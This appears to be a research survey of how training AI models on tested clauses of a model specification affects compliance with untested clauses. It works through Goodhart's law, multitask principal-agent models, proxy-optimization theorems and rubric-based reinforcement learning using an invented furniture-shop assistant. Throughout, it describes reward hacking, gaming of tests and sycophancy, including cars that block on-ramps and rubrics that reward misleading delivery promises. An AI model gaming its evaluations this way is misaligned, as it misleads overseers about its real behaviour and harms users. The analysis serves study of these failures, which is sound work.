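# How optimizing for tested clauses affects the untested rules of an AI specification

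## How a specification is turned into tests and training targets

A model specification is a document that sets out how an AI model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow, what it should refuse, and how open it should be about what it does not know. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one that it calls a constitution. Both companies use these documents to guide training, and outside researchers use them to judge the finished models. Developers test only some of the requirements and use the results to change the model. Its adherence to the untested requirements may also improve, stay the same, or get worse.

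The two documents differ in how much they rely on rules, which matters for testing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganized the guidance around five values, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still reads the result as a body of rules for action. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by contrast, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer to cultivate good judgment and keep strict rules for a few high-stakes cases, though they accept that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate.

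### Cutting the document into clauses

To test a specification, someone must first divide it into clauses, each a single requirement that a response can meet or break. How to divide it is a matter of choice. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extracted 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec for *SpecEval*, an audit of 16 models against published rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026) extracted 225 from a later version for OpenAI's own test suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Some passages yield no clauses. For example, OpenAI promises never to use background instructions in ChatGPT to make the model deliberately less objective, but no single response can break that promise because it concerns the company's conduct.

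In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant under a specification of ten clauses. The shop's test suite, meaning the prompts and grading rules it uses to check compliance, covers six of them.

| | Clause | Test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse to reveal a customer's personal data to anyone else | Yes |
| 2 | State the 30-day refund rule correctly | Yes |
| 3 | Answer in the customer's language | Yes |
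| 4 | Promise no discount that staff have not approved | Yes |
| 5 | Pass the customer to a person on request | Yes |
| 6 | Keep replies under 150 words | Yes |
| 7 | Admit uncertainty when stock or delivery information is missing | No: expensive to test |
| 8 | Be kind to an angry customer without hiding that the complaint is mistaken | No: staff disagree on good answers |
| 9 | Check with the customer before changing an order, however long the conversation | No: needs a long simulated task |
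| 10 | Mention past orders only when they bear on the request | No: added last month |

### From a clause to a verdict

To test clause 1, someone writes a prompt that makes it hard to follow, such as a message from a person who claims to be a customer's spouse and wants the new delivery address. The prompt needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading one response. This rubric needs only one criterion, which fails any reply that gives away any part of the address. The shop gives the prompt to the assistant and passes the reply to a judge, a language model that grades responses. If the shop does this with fifty such prompts, the share of replies that pass is the compliance rate for clause 1.

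OpenAI's suite works in much this way. In one of Guo and Wolfe's examples, a developer has told a model named HaikuBot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three romantic ones to choose from. Only a single haiku passes the rubric. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The median is the final score, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliance, while a 5 is a failure. The rubric does not cover the quality of the haiku, because Guo and Wolfe deliberately limit it to the crux of the prompt.

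Ahmed and colleagues used models for more of the work. One model invents scenarios and writes the prompts, the model under audit answers them, and a judge returns true or false with an explanation. They kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to elicit responses ranging from clear compliance to clear violation. A compliance rate on such prompts is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of how often a model breaks the rule in ordinary use.

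A verdict of true or false makes sense only if the clause has a settled meaning, and often it does not. The judge in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) has a third option, "ambiguous", for responses that the Model Spec neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids. Without that option, a judge has to choose true or false, and it may decide by the literal wording. Under one statement in the Model Spec, models were to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this is one of the most direct ways a chatbot can help prevent imminent harm.

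Judges also raise false alarms. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, used automated judges to look for cases in which two commercial models complied with harmful requests. The judges flagged 312 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 19. The reviewers rejected a case if the reply did not really comply or if the prompt no longer asked for anything harmful. When real failures are rare, as they were in that study, even a fairly accurate judge will produce mostly false alarms. Still, a developer who trained on those 312 verdicts would have been correcting much behavior that was acceptable.

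### Why some clauses have no test

Good tests take money and time. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt in OpenAI's suite. The team also wrote sample responses for each prompt, had people label them, and checked that the rubric led to the same verdicts. For the furniture shop, clause 7 is harder to test than clause 1, because someone has to find questions the assistant cannot answer and confirm that it cannot. The governance researcher Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that deadlines make this worse.

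For other clauses, nobody can write the rubric because people disagree about the right answer. Chan contrasts a ban on certain content, which is fairly easy to check, with a duty to balance two principles. OpenAI acknowledges that its models often work in areas where no single answer is generally accepted, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) lists testability as an advantage of specific rules over judgment. Clause 8 has no agreed answer either, since two experienced staff members could read the same reply to an angry customer and disagree about whether it was kind, candid, both or neither.

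Other requirements apply only over a long conversation or when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task with tools instead of just answering. Guo and Wolfe left agentic settings and images out of their suite (OpenAI measures those internally by other means) and used only simple everyday requests without trick prompts. Chan notes that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, the report OpenAI published with that coding model, covers the destruction of data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. The shop has the same gap at clause 9.

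New clauses lack tests because they are new. OpenAI released its suite in March 2026, so that release could not have contained tests written for clauses added later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a section added in August, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a subsection on using context that was among the October additions. Guo and Wolfe plan to update the suite along with the document. But OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, so the models may well not yet follow a new clause during the period when it has no test.

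Regulation and existing benchmarks fill only some of these gaps. According to Chan, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, but any duty to document compliance probably covers only behavior linked to the systemic risks the code recognizes. Moshood and colleagues collected 56 safety claims from two system cards. These claims report what a model does, so they are not quite clauses. Prompts could test 29 of them, and a search of a standard safety benchmark for prompts in the same subject areas found a suitable one for 17.

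The untested clauses therefore tend to be those that require judgment, apply to long tasks or were added recently. Because of these differences, results on the tested clauses would be a doubtful guide to how well a model follows the untested ones, even if nobody trained on the tests.

### Four routes from the suite to the model

A test suite shapes a model only if developers use it as a training target, meaning a measure they try to improve. They can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, as a template for training data, to choose between versions of the model, or as a list of failures to fix. Only the first two uses put the tests directly into training.

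In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many thousands of repetitions change the model's habits. If the shop uses its judge as the grader, a reply that protects the delivery address earns 1 and a reply that leaks it earns 0. Clauses 7 to 10 don't affect the reward, so any change in how well the model follows them is a side effect. The judge's mistakes also affect training. A model rewarded by the CPR judge, for example, would learn to withhold the instructions. Ahmed and colleagues warn of this, noting that developers increasingly turn written statements into reward signals.

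The data route trains the model by imitation. Staff or another model write conversations that resemble the tests, add good answers, and train the model to produce similar ones. Data modeled on the shop's suite would therefore have the same four gaps. Anthropic describes a similar method that starts from its constitution instead of a test suite. Claude models use the constitution to generate conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. Because this data draws on the whole document, it can cover clauses that no test covers.

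A developer can select for the tested clauses without training on the tests, by using the scores to choose between candidate versions. Suppose the shop has two versions of its assistant. Version A follows the six tested clauses 92 percent of the time and the four untested ones 60 percent of the time. Version B follows the tested clauses 89 percent of the time and the untested ones 80 percent of the time. The shop sees only the scores on the tested clauses, so it ships version A. It is hard to establish to what extent developers use specification tests this way. Guo and Wolfe say that OpenAI's safety and capability evaluations have long informed its release decisions and that the Model Spec suite complements them, but they don't say that the suite decides between candidates.

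Staff can also read the list of failures and fix them directly. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, and fixes either the model or the document. This route is more open to untested clauses than the others, because user complaints can add violations of those clauses to the list. But users rarely report some failures because they don't recognize them. Chan observes that a person may not recognize manipulation. Similarly, a furniture customer who gets a confident wrong answer about delivery may blame the courier.

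### Goodhart's law, neglect and decline

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward a version of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A test score starts out as decent evidence of how well a model follows its specification, because whatever makes a model good at following the tested clauses usually makes it good at following the others too. Once developers optimize for the score itself, they can raise it in ways that don't improve compliance with the rest of the specification. The law doesn't predict how large this effect will be, or whether compliance with the untested clauses will stay the same or get worse.

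Suppose the shop's assistant starts at 70 percent compliance on all ten clauses, and training raises the six tested ones to 90. If the four untested clauses rise to 75, that is relative neglect, because they improved less than the tested ones. If they fall to 60, that is absolute decline. The suite's score is 90 in both cases. Even the average over all ten clauses, if the shop could compute it, would rise from 70 to 84 with neglect and to 78 with decline.

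Relative neglect happens easily because staff time and training are limited, and whatever goes into clause 1 does not go into clause 8. Absolute decline also requires that work on one clause make compliance with another worse. The shop's specification contains a likely example. Clause 6 rewards short replies, and one way to shorten a reply is to drop the sentence, required by clause 7, admitting that the delivery date is a guess.

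This effect, in which training on some clauses changes compliance with others, is called spillover, and it can also be beneficial. An assistant that learns to guard addresses may become more careful with order histories, which would improve compliance with clause 10. Askell and colleagues think spillover can also change how a model sees itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding and give no measurements.

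Neglect and decline require different evidence. A gap between tested and untested clauses after training is weak evidence of neglect on its own, because the untested clauses were often harder to begin with. The relevant comparison is how much each group improved. Showing decline requires measuring the same untested clauses before and after training, with the same judge and wording, and comparing the result with a model that did not get the training in question. Both kinds of evidence require some test of the untested clauses, so researchers use held-out clauses, which they measure but don't use to train the model or choose between versions.

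## Formal models of effort shifting to tested clauses

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they too can reward only what they can measure. Economists study it with principal-agent models, in which a principal sets the rewards and an agent decides how to respond. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to drill the basic skills that standardized exams cover. In the model, either side can be right, depending on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other harder or easier.

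### The multitask model

Two kinds of effort are enough to show this. An agent puts effort t into tested clauses and effort u into untested ones. Each unit of tested effort earns w, which the tests determine. Each unit of untested effort earns v, which comes from somewhere else. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking even if nobody paid them for it, and v plays that part here. The agent chooses t and u to maximize its earnings minus its costs:

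wt + vu − [½(t² + u²) + γtu]

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. The γ term links the two tasks. If γ is positive, effort on one task raises the cost of an extra unit of effort on the other, and economists call the tasks substitutes. If γ is negative, it lowers that cost, and the tasks are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the same definitions and compares them to how one dimension of an AI system's output can constrain another. The problem has a sensible solution only if γ lies between −1 and 1.

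At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of effort costs exactly what it earns. That gives two equations, t + γu = w and u + γt = v, and solving them gives

u = (v − γw)/(1 − γ²) and t = (w − γv)/(1 − γ²).

Now fix v at 0.5 and raise the reward for tested effort from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Tested effort t, before and after | Untested effort u, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 0.33 → 0.87 | 0.33 → 0.07 |
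| Independent (γ = 0) | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 1.00 → 1.53 | 1.00 → 1.27 |

Tested effort rises in every row, so somebody who saw only the test results could not tell what happened in the right-hand column. The top row also shows that untested effort can fall without the agent reaching a limit on its total effort, which rises from 0.67 to 0.93. Untested effort falls because the extra tested effort makes it harder, and at w = 1.0 the agent gives it up altogether.

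The higher reward can still benefit the principal. With γ at 0.5, tested effort rises by 0.53 and untested effort falls by 0.27, so the principal loses only if a unit of untested effort is worth more than twice a unit of tested effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward contains the same comparison. Without measurement noise, it reduces here to the value of tested effort minus γ times the value of untested effort. If both values are 1, the best reward is 0.5 for substitutes, 1 for independent tasks and 1.5 for complements. So an employer or developer who knows that two tasks are complements should set the reward for the measurable one above that task's own value.

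Much of the 1991 paper concerns an extreme case, in which the agent cares how much total effort the work takes but not how that effort is divided among tasks. Any reward for the measured task then leads the agent to put all its effort there. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum and no bonus for punctuality. The equivalent for a developer would be to run the tests but never train on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The furniture shop could send refund questions to one model and complaints to a second. It could not assign clause 6, on short replies, and clause 7, on admitting uncertainty, to different models, because both apply to the same reply.

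### What γ could mean in training a model

Unlike teachers, a language model doesn't have limited hours or get tired, so it is not obvious what γ stands for when the agent is a model.

The people who train the model have limited hours, so for them tested and untested clauses are substitutes. When a teacher stops teaching essays, that year's students write worse essays, but a model whose trainers ignore clause 8 for a year still follows it about as well as before, until some other training changes the model. To explain an absolute decline in how well the model follows untested clauses, γ has to represent something in the training itself.

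One candidate is conflict within individual replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains an identity that makes this precise for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward learned from people's preferences steers the model and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from the model it started as (the base model). Take any behavior g that a reply may show, such as admitting uncertainty. At the optimum of this training, the average of g changes by

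Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward outweighs the penalty, Z is the average of e^(βr), and the covariance runs over the base model's own replies to the prompt. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the same kind of identity for the gain in true reward. In plain terms, training on the reward raises an unrewarded behavior if the base model's high-scoring replies already tend to show it, and lowers it if they tend to lack it.

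Suppose the shop samples 100 replies to a question about a late delivery, and rewards replies under 150 words with 1 and longer ones with 0. Of the 60 short replies, 20 admit that the date is a guess, as do 30 of the 40 long ones. With e^β set to 9, training multiplies the odds of a short reply over a long one by nine. Short replies rise from 60 to 93 percent of the total, and replies that admit uncertainty fall from 50 to 36 percent. If 40 of the short replies and 10 of the long ones had admitted uncertainty instead, the same training would have raised the share that do from 50 to 64 percent.

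This reading of γ is attractive because a developer could check its sign before training by grading a sample of replies on both clauses. But it applies to one prompt at a time, and only to prompts with a reward. Clause 9, on checking before changing an order, matters late in long conversations of a kind the shop never trained on. Behavior there depends on how the training generalizes, which the identity doesn't cover.

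Another reading is geometric. A reward model, the network that computes the reward, represents a reply internally as a long list of numbers, and each term of the reward corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a tool that compares these directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The tool labels two terms aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Nadaf's own results are a reason for caution in taking conflict to mean γ > 0, because they suggest that a reward model's geometry may be a poor guide to the effects of training against it. In two widely used reward models, the linear contribution of an internal component to the score did not predict how the score changed when Nadaf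 swapped that component out, with correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

### The theorem on unmentioned attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gets a much harsher result by removing v and making competition for resources unavoidable. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The human gives a robot a proxy, a simplified objective that includes only some of them. A resource limit prevents the robot from raising all the attributes without end, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization of the proxy settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

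The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum. Every attribute uses some of the shared resource, so lowering this one slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could use to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. The new state would stay within the resource limit and score higher on the proxy, so the robot would not have settled on the original state.

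The paper's running example is a system that recommends content. It affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the designers put only the first two into the proxy. The value to the designers is the sum of all four, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose (these starting values are invented) that all four begin at 4 and cannot go below 0. The squares then add up to 64, which leaves some slack. If the system uses up the slack first, it can raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each without changing diversity or well-being. These two are then neglected only relative to the others, and total value rises from 16 to 19.7. After that, the system can raise revenue and engagement further only by lowering diversity and well-being in absolute terms. It finishes with revenue and engagement at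 7.1, diversity and well-being at 0, and a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

This argument depends on the shared limit, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write as a single constraint that tightens whenever any attribute rises. Lowering one attribute therefore always makes room to raise the others. They also assume that the robot can lower one attribute without changing the rest. If a single habit of caution protects both delivery addresses and order histories, a model cannot reduce its protection of one to increase its protection of the other, and the step in the proof fails.

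Two further assumptions fit specifications badly. The first is that the proxy rewards more of each mentioned attribute without limit, whereas a compliance rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Once the model fully complies with the shop's six tested clauses, it has nothing left to gain by sacrificing the other four. The second is that the optimizer runs to completion. The theorem does not give the rate at which damage accumulates, so a developer who stops early cannot use it to predict how much to expect.

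Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the outcome is worse overall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth illustrates this with a world that contains only happiness x and beauty y, and whose value is x + y, subject to the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x of about 4.25 and y of 0. If the world began with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though all its beauty is gone. Neth therefore distinguishes the loss relative to the best possible state, which is about 2.4 in both cases, from the loss relative to the starting point, which is about 1.75 in the first case and negative in the second.

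Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a second theorem, under which optimization eventually makes the world arbitrarily bad. It requires that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and Neth shows that its main condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth proposes a more useful condition, since a developer can at least argue about whether it holds. Proxy optimization ends in a worse state than it started in if some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Clause 7 meets this condition if the shop would prefer its current assistant to one that never admits uncertainty, however well the new one guards addresses and states the refund rule.

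The 2021 paper also shows that small improvements in the proxy raise total value if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the robot wastes nothing. This supports testing the most important clauses first and stopping optimization well short of its limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the best possible state if the human keeps switching the proxy between the attributes that matter most and least, while the robot holds everything else fixed. Neth objects that the human must then be able to measure every attribute eventually, which people who resort to proxies usually can't do. This objection is weaker for clauses that are untested only because tests are expensive than for clauses on which staff disagree.

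### Reward hacking under finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They argue that any optimized AI agent will do this, whatever the training method, and that fixing individual cases will not end it.

They start from five axioms:

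1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent divides a finite budget of effort among the dimensions.
5. When an agent can combine tools, a fixed share of the possible pairs of tools each adds a new dimension of quality.

Wang and Huang intend these assumptions to be undeniable, and the fourth seems to be, since all computation is finite. But their proof also needs each dimension of quality to depend on its own separate share of the effort. They introduce this assumption later, in the equations for how effort produces quality. It is easy to deny, since refusing to reveal an address, for example, takes no more computation than revealing it.

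From this, Wang and Huang derive a distortion index, which compares how much weight the agent gives a dimension with how much the designer wants it to have. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to goals it has absorbed from the designer. For an untested dimension, the index is 1 − λ. For a tested one, it is 1 − λ plus λ times the ratio of the reward to the designer's true weight. Untested dimensions therefore always have the lowest index. A tested dimension can have an index above 1 if its reward is higher than the designer's true weight. They explain flattery as a case of this, in which the people who grade replies prefer pleasing answers to correct ones and so reward pleasing answers too highly.

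Suppose the shop values its ten clauses equally, rewards each of the six tested ones at exactly its value, and has a model with λ of 0.5. The index is then 1 for tested clauses and 0.5 for untested ones. Suppose quality is the square root of effort and the agent has 10 units of effort. An ideal agent would spend 1 unit on each clause, for a quality of 1. This agent spends 1.43 units on each tested clause and 0.36 on each untested one, and its quality on each untested clause is 0.6.

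Wang and Huang describe this as under-investment relative to an ideal agent with the same budget, not relative to an earlier version of the model. If the shop's next model has a budget of 40 and λ is unchanged, its quality is 1.2 on the untested clauses and 2.4 on the tested ones, while the ideal is 2. If the previous model had a quality of 1 on everything, quality on the untested clauses has risen by a fifth, even though the new model still neglects them relative to the ideal. Their quality falls in absolute terms only if λ rises while the budget stays the same or grows too slowly to compensate. Since successive models usually become more capable, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a new model will follow untested clauses less well than the old one did.

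According to Wang and Huang, AI has an advantage over human workplaces because a developer can compute the index before release. The developer can get the reward's sensitivity to each dimension from the reward model and the true weights from surveys of experts or users. Nadaf's library includes a version of the index that instead scores how well a set of test prompts covers each dimension and reports the shortfall. A developer would still have to measure whether behavior gets worse where coverage falls short.

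Their most striking claim is that as an agent gains tools, test coverage falls toward zero unless spending on tests grows with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact, 10 tools bring at least 32 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools bring at least 2,575. A developer who adds two tests per tool covers about 62 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 8 percent with 100. The arithmetic is right, but whether the premise is right again depends on how the model generalizes. Under the fifth axiom, behavior with each of two tools does not fully determine behavior with the pair. However, a model that has properly learned to ask before deleting anything might ask no matter which tools it has.

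Wang and Huang then conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, but this does not follow from their model. They say their first proposition shows that distortion rises with the untested share, but it shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. In the shop's version of their model, the agent falls short of the ideal total quality by 4.4 percent when tests cover 60 percent of the clauses, 5.7 percent when they cover a third, 3.5 percent at a tenth and 0.5 percent at a hundredth. The loss shrinks at very low coverage because there are few tested clauses for effort to shift to. The claim does hold if the total reward stays the same as coverage falls, so that each remaining test carries more weight. The loss is then 7 percent at 60 percent coverage and 45 percent at a tenth. A company that chases one famous benchmark may well be in that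 position, but this is an additional assumption about how hard the developer pushes on the tests rather than how many there are.

They also reject using one overall grade for a whole task, arguing that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This seems mistaken too, because the designer's own objective in their model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an agent that optimized it would behave ideally. The grade needs to respond to each clause in the right proportion. A judge that reads the whole specification might or might not come closer to that than six narrow tests, and the number of outputs doesn't determine which.

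Wang and Huang propose a test that gives the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measures quality on dimensions outside the evaluation. They concede that untested dimensions can "free-ride" on effort spent on correlated tested ones, but say this only weakens the distortion, and does not remove it, when the correlation is imperfect.

### When a correlation breaks under optimization

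Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the real goal in the behavior they have seen. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions of a base policy, meaning the behavior before optimization. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

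One of their examples is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized for speed alone, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a toy gridworld, and in a language model trained on a learned reward. For the language model, they used the score from a larger reward model as the true reward, and it fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

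This account does not assume a budget of effort. The correlation broke because optimization led to behavior that the base policy almost never produced and that nobody had in mind when choosing the proxy. Tested and untested clauses can therefore act as substitutes under optimization pressure even if they look like complements in everyday replies.

The covariance identity shows how this can happen within a single prompt. Suppose that 50 of 100 replies from the shop's assistant score 0 on the tested clauses, and 10 of those admit uncertainty. Another 49 score 1, and 39 of those admit uncertainty. The last reply is one confident sentence that scores 3 and admits no uncertainty. Overall, higher scores go with more admissions, and under mild training, with e^β at 3, the share of replies that admit uncertainty rises from 49 to 57 percent. Under strong training, with e^β at 30, the share falls to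 4 percent because the reply that scored 3 now makes up most of the output.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that says how far a developer can trust the correlation. Measure improvements in standard deviations under the base policy, let r be the correlation, and let χ² (chi-squared) be a measure of how far the new behavior has drifted from the old. The true improvement is then at least

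(1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a drift of 1, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.5. With the same proxy improvement but a drift of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the developer can't rule out a loss. In the experiments, penalties on drift prevented the damage. The best traffic policy trained with a penalty scored −1.15, twice as good as the base policy, and the best language model scored 16.94. The harm from optimizing a correlated test therefore depends heavily on how far the developer optimizes. Keeping the trained model close to its starting point gives up some of the gain on the tested clauses to reduce the risk to the untested ones.

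However, the bound depends on r, which developers seldom know. To estimate r for clause 7, the shop would have to grade a sample of ordinary replies against that clause, and if it can do that, the clause isn't really untestable.

### Losing an attribute that the tests include

Testing a clause does not guarantee its protection either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) changes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setup so that the proxy includes every attribute the human cares about and always rewards more of each. The proxy may still differ from the human's values in how it trades one attribute against another.

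In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but makes customers less satisfied. Every point on the boundary of what the budget allows is optimal for some proxy that rewards both attributes, including the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

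Their theorem generalizes this. Call a state efficient if nobody can improve one attribute without reducing another. Some proxy that includes every attribute will lead to an outcome as bad as a given level if and only if some efficient state is that bad. The theorem establishes that such proxies exist, but it does not establish how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural proxies to do better in practice when the alignment condition is strong.

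Still, a mild version is easy to produce by accident. Suppose the shop rewards the average compliance rate over its six tested clauses, and all six start at 90 percent. Training raises five of them to 96 and lets clause 4, on unapproved discounts, fall to 70. The average rises to 91.7, so a training algorithm that receives only the average will treat the change as an improvement. A developer who reads the six results separately will notice the drop in clause 4, but would not see a similar drop in clause 7, which is untested.

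### Whether tested and untested clauses compete

Most of these models assume that attributes or tasks compete. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, raising any attribute tightens a shared constraint, and Wang and Huang use a fixed budget. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) divides an AI agent's computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorized task that earns it a proxy score, so capacity used for one is unavailable to the other. Cross and colleagues' model is slightly more flexible, because the danger disappears if one achievable state is best on every attribute at once. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model leaves open whether tasks compete, since γ can be negative.

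The assumption is plainly right for some pairs of clauses. Clauses 6 and 7 must share the same 150 words. A model trained hard to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse some harmless ones that it can't tell apart from them. For many other pairs, it is hard to say what the scarce resource would be. For example, answering in the customer's language uses nothing that the assistant needs to check before changing an order.

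These models leave out that a neural network produces every reply with the same weights, so an update aimed at one clause changes, at least slightly, how the assistant responds to everything else. Beneficial spillover, such as from clause 1 to clause 10, corresponds to a negative γ in the multitask model. With γ at −0.5 and v at zero, so that the agent's only reward comes from the tests, a test reward of 0.9 still raises untested effort to 0.6.

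Generalization can also do harm, even when resources aren't scarce. In Askell and colleagues' example, a model that always recommends professional help would draw a bad lesson from a rule it follows perfectly. Showing that tested and untested clauses don't compete for resources would therefore remove one reason to expect decline, but harmful generalization would remain another.

A specification probably has no single γ. The shop has 24 pairs of one tested and one untested clause, and some will be substitutes, some complements and many close to independent. An average can hide these differences completely. If the two non-zero rows of the table above describe two separate pairs, then raising the test reward from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces untested effort from 0.33 to 0.07 in one pair and increases it from 1.00 to 1.27 in the other. The average stays at 0.67. A developer who measured only average spillover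 would conclude that training on the tests had no side effects, even though effort on one untested clause had nearly disappeared.

A developer can find the sign of γ for a given pair of clauses by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one gets a larger reward for clause 6, and comparing how well they follow clause 7, which neither copy trained on. In the multitask model, each extra unit of reward changes untested effort by −γ/(1 − γ²), so the clauses are substitutes if effort on clause 7 falls and complements if it rises. Repeating the comparison at several reward strengths would check whether this relationship holds, since a pair that looks complementary under light training may not stay that way.

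## Experiments in which scored criteria improve and unscored qualities decline

Rubric-based reinforcement learning, which rewards each reply according to its score on a rubric, provides some of the most direct evidence on whether training on some requirements harms others. Researchers can measure qualities that the rubric left out, both before and after training. In two experiments on medical questions, the rubric score rose while several of those qualities fell below their starting level. The researchers disagree about the cause, and some other domains showed no such decline.

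### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) established the method for open-ended questions, whose answers a program can't check. For each prompt, a language model writes a rubric from a reference answer and labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The template puts critical facts under "essential" and conciseness, where relevant, under "optional".

The reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the reply does well. Let w be a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something bad, and let g be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the reply and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

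R = [Σ wg (over positive weights) + Σ |w|(1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w| (over all weights).

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), favors replies that score above the average of those written for the same prompt.

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop whether a sofa will arrive by Friday. The rubric gives 4 points for admitting that the date is an estimate, 2 for stating the refund rule, 2 for a tracking link and 1 for offering to bring in a person. Offering an unapproved discount has a weight of −1, and a reply that avoids it earns 1 point. A reply that promises Friday delivery but meets every other criterion earns 6 out of 10, or 0.6. A reply that admits the date is an estimate and offers no discount, but does nothing else on the list, earns 0.5, so training would favor the misleading reply.

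A rubric resembles a partly tested specification. Its criteria correspond to the tested clauses, and the other qualities of a good reply, such as keeping to the question, correspond to the untested ones. But a clause applies to thousands of prompts, while a criterion may apply to only one, such as a requirement to explain why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy. The model also doesn't see the rubric during training, but it can learn a habit that satisfies many rubrics at once, such as covering more topics.

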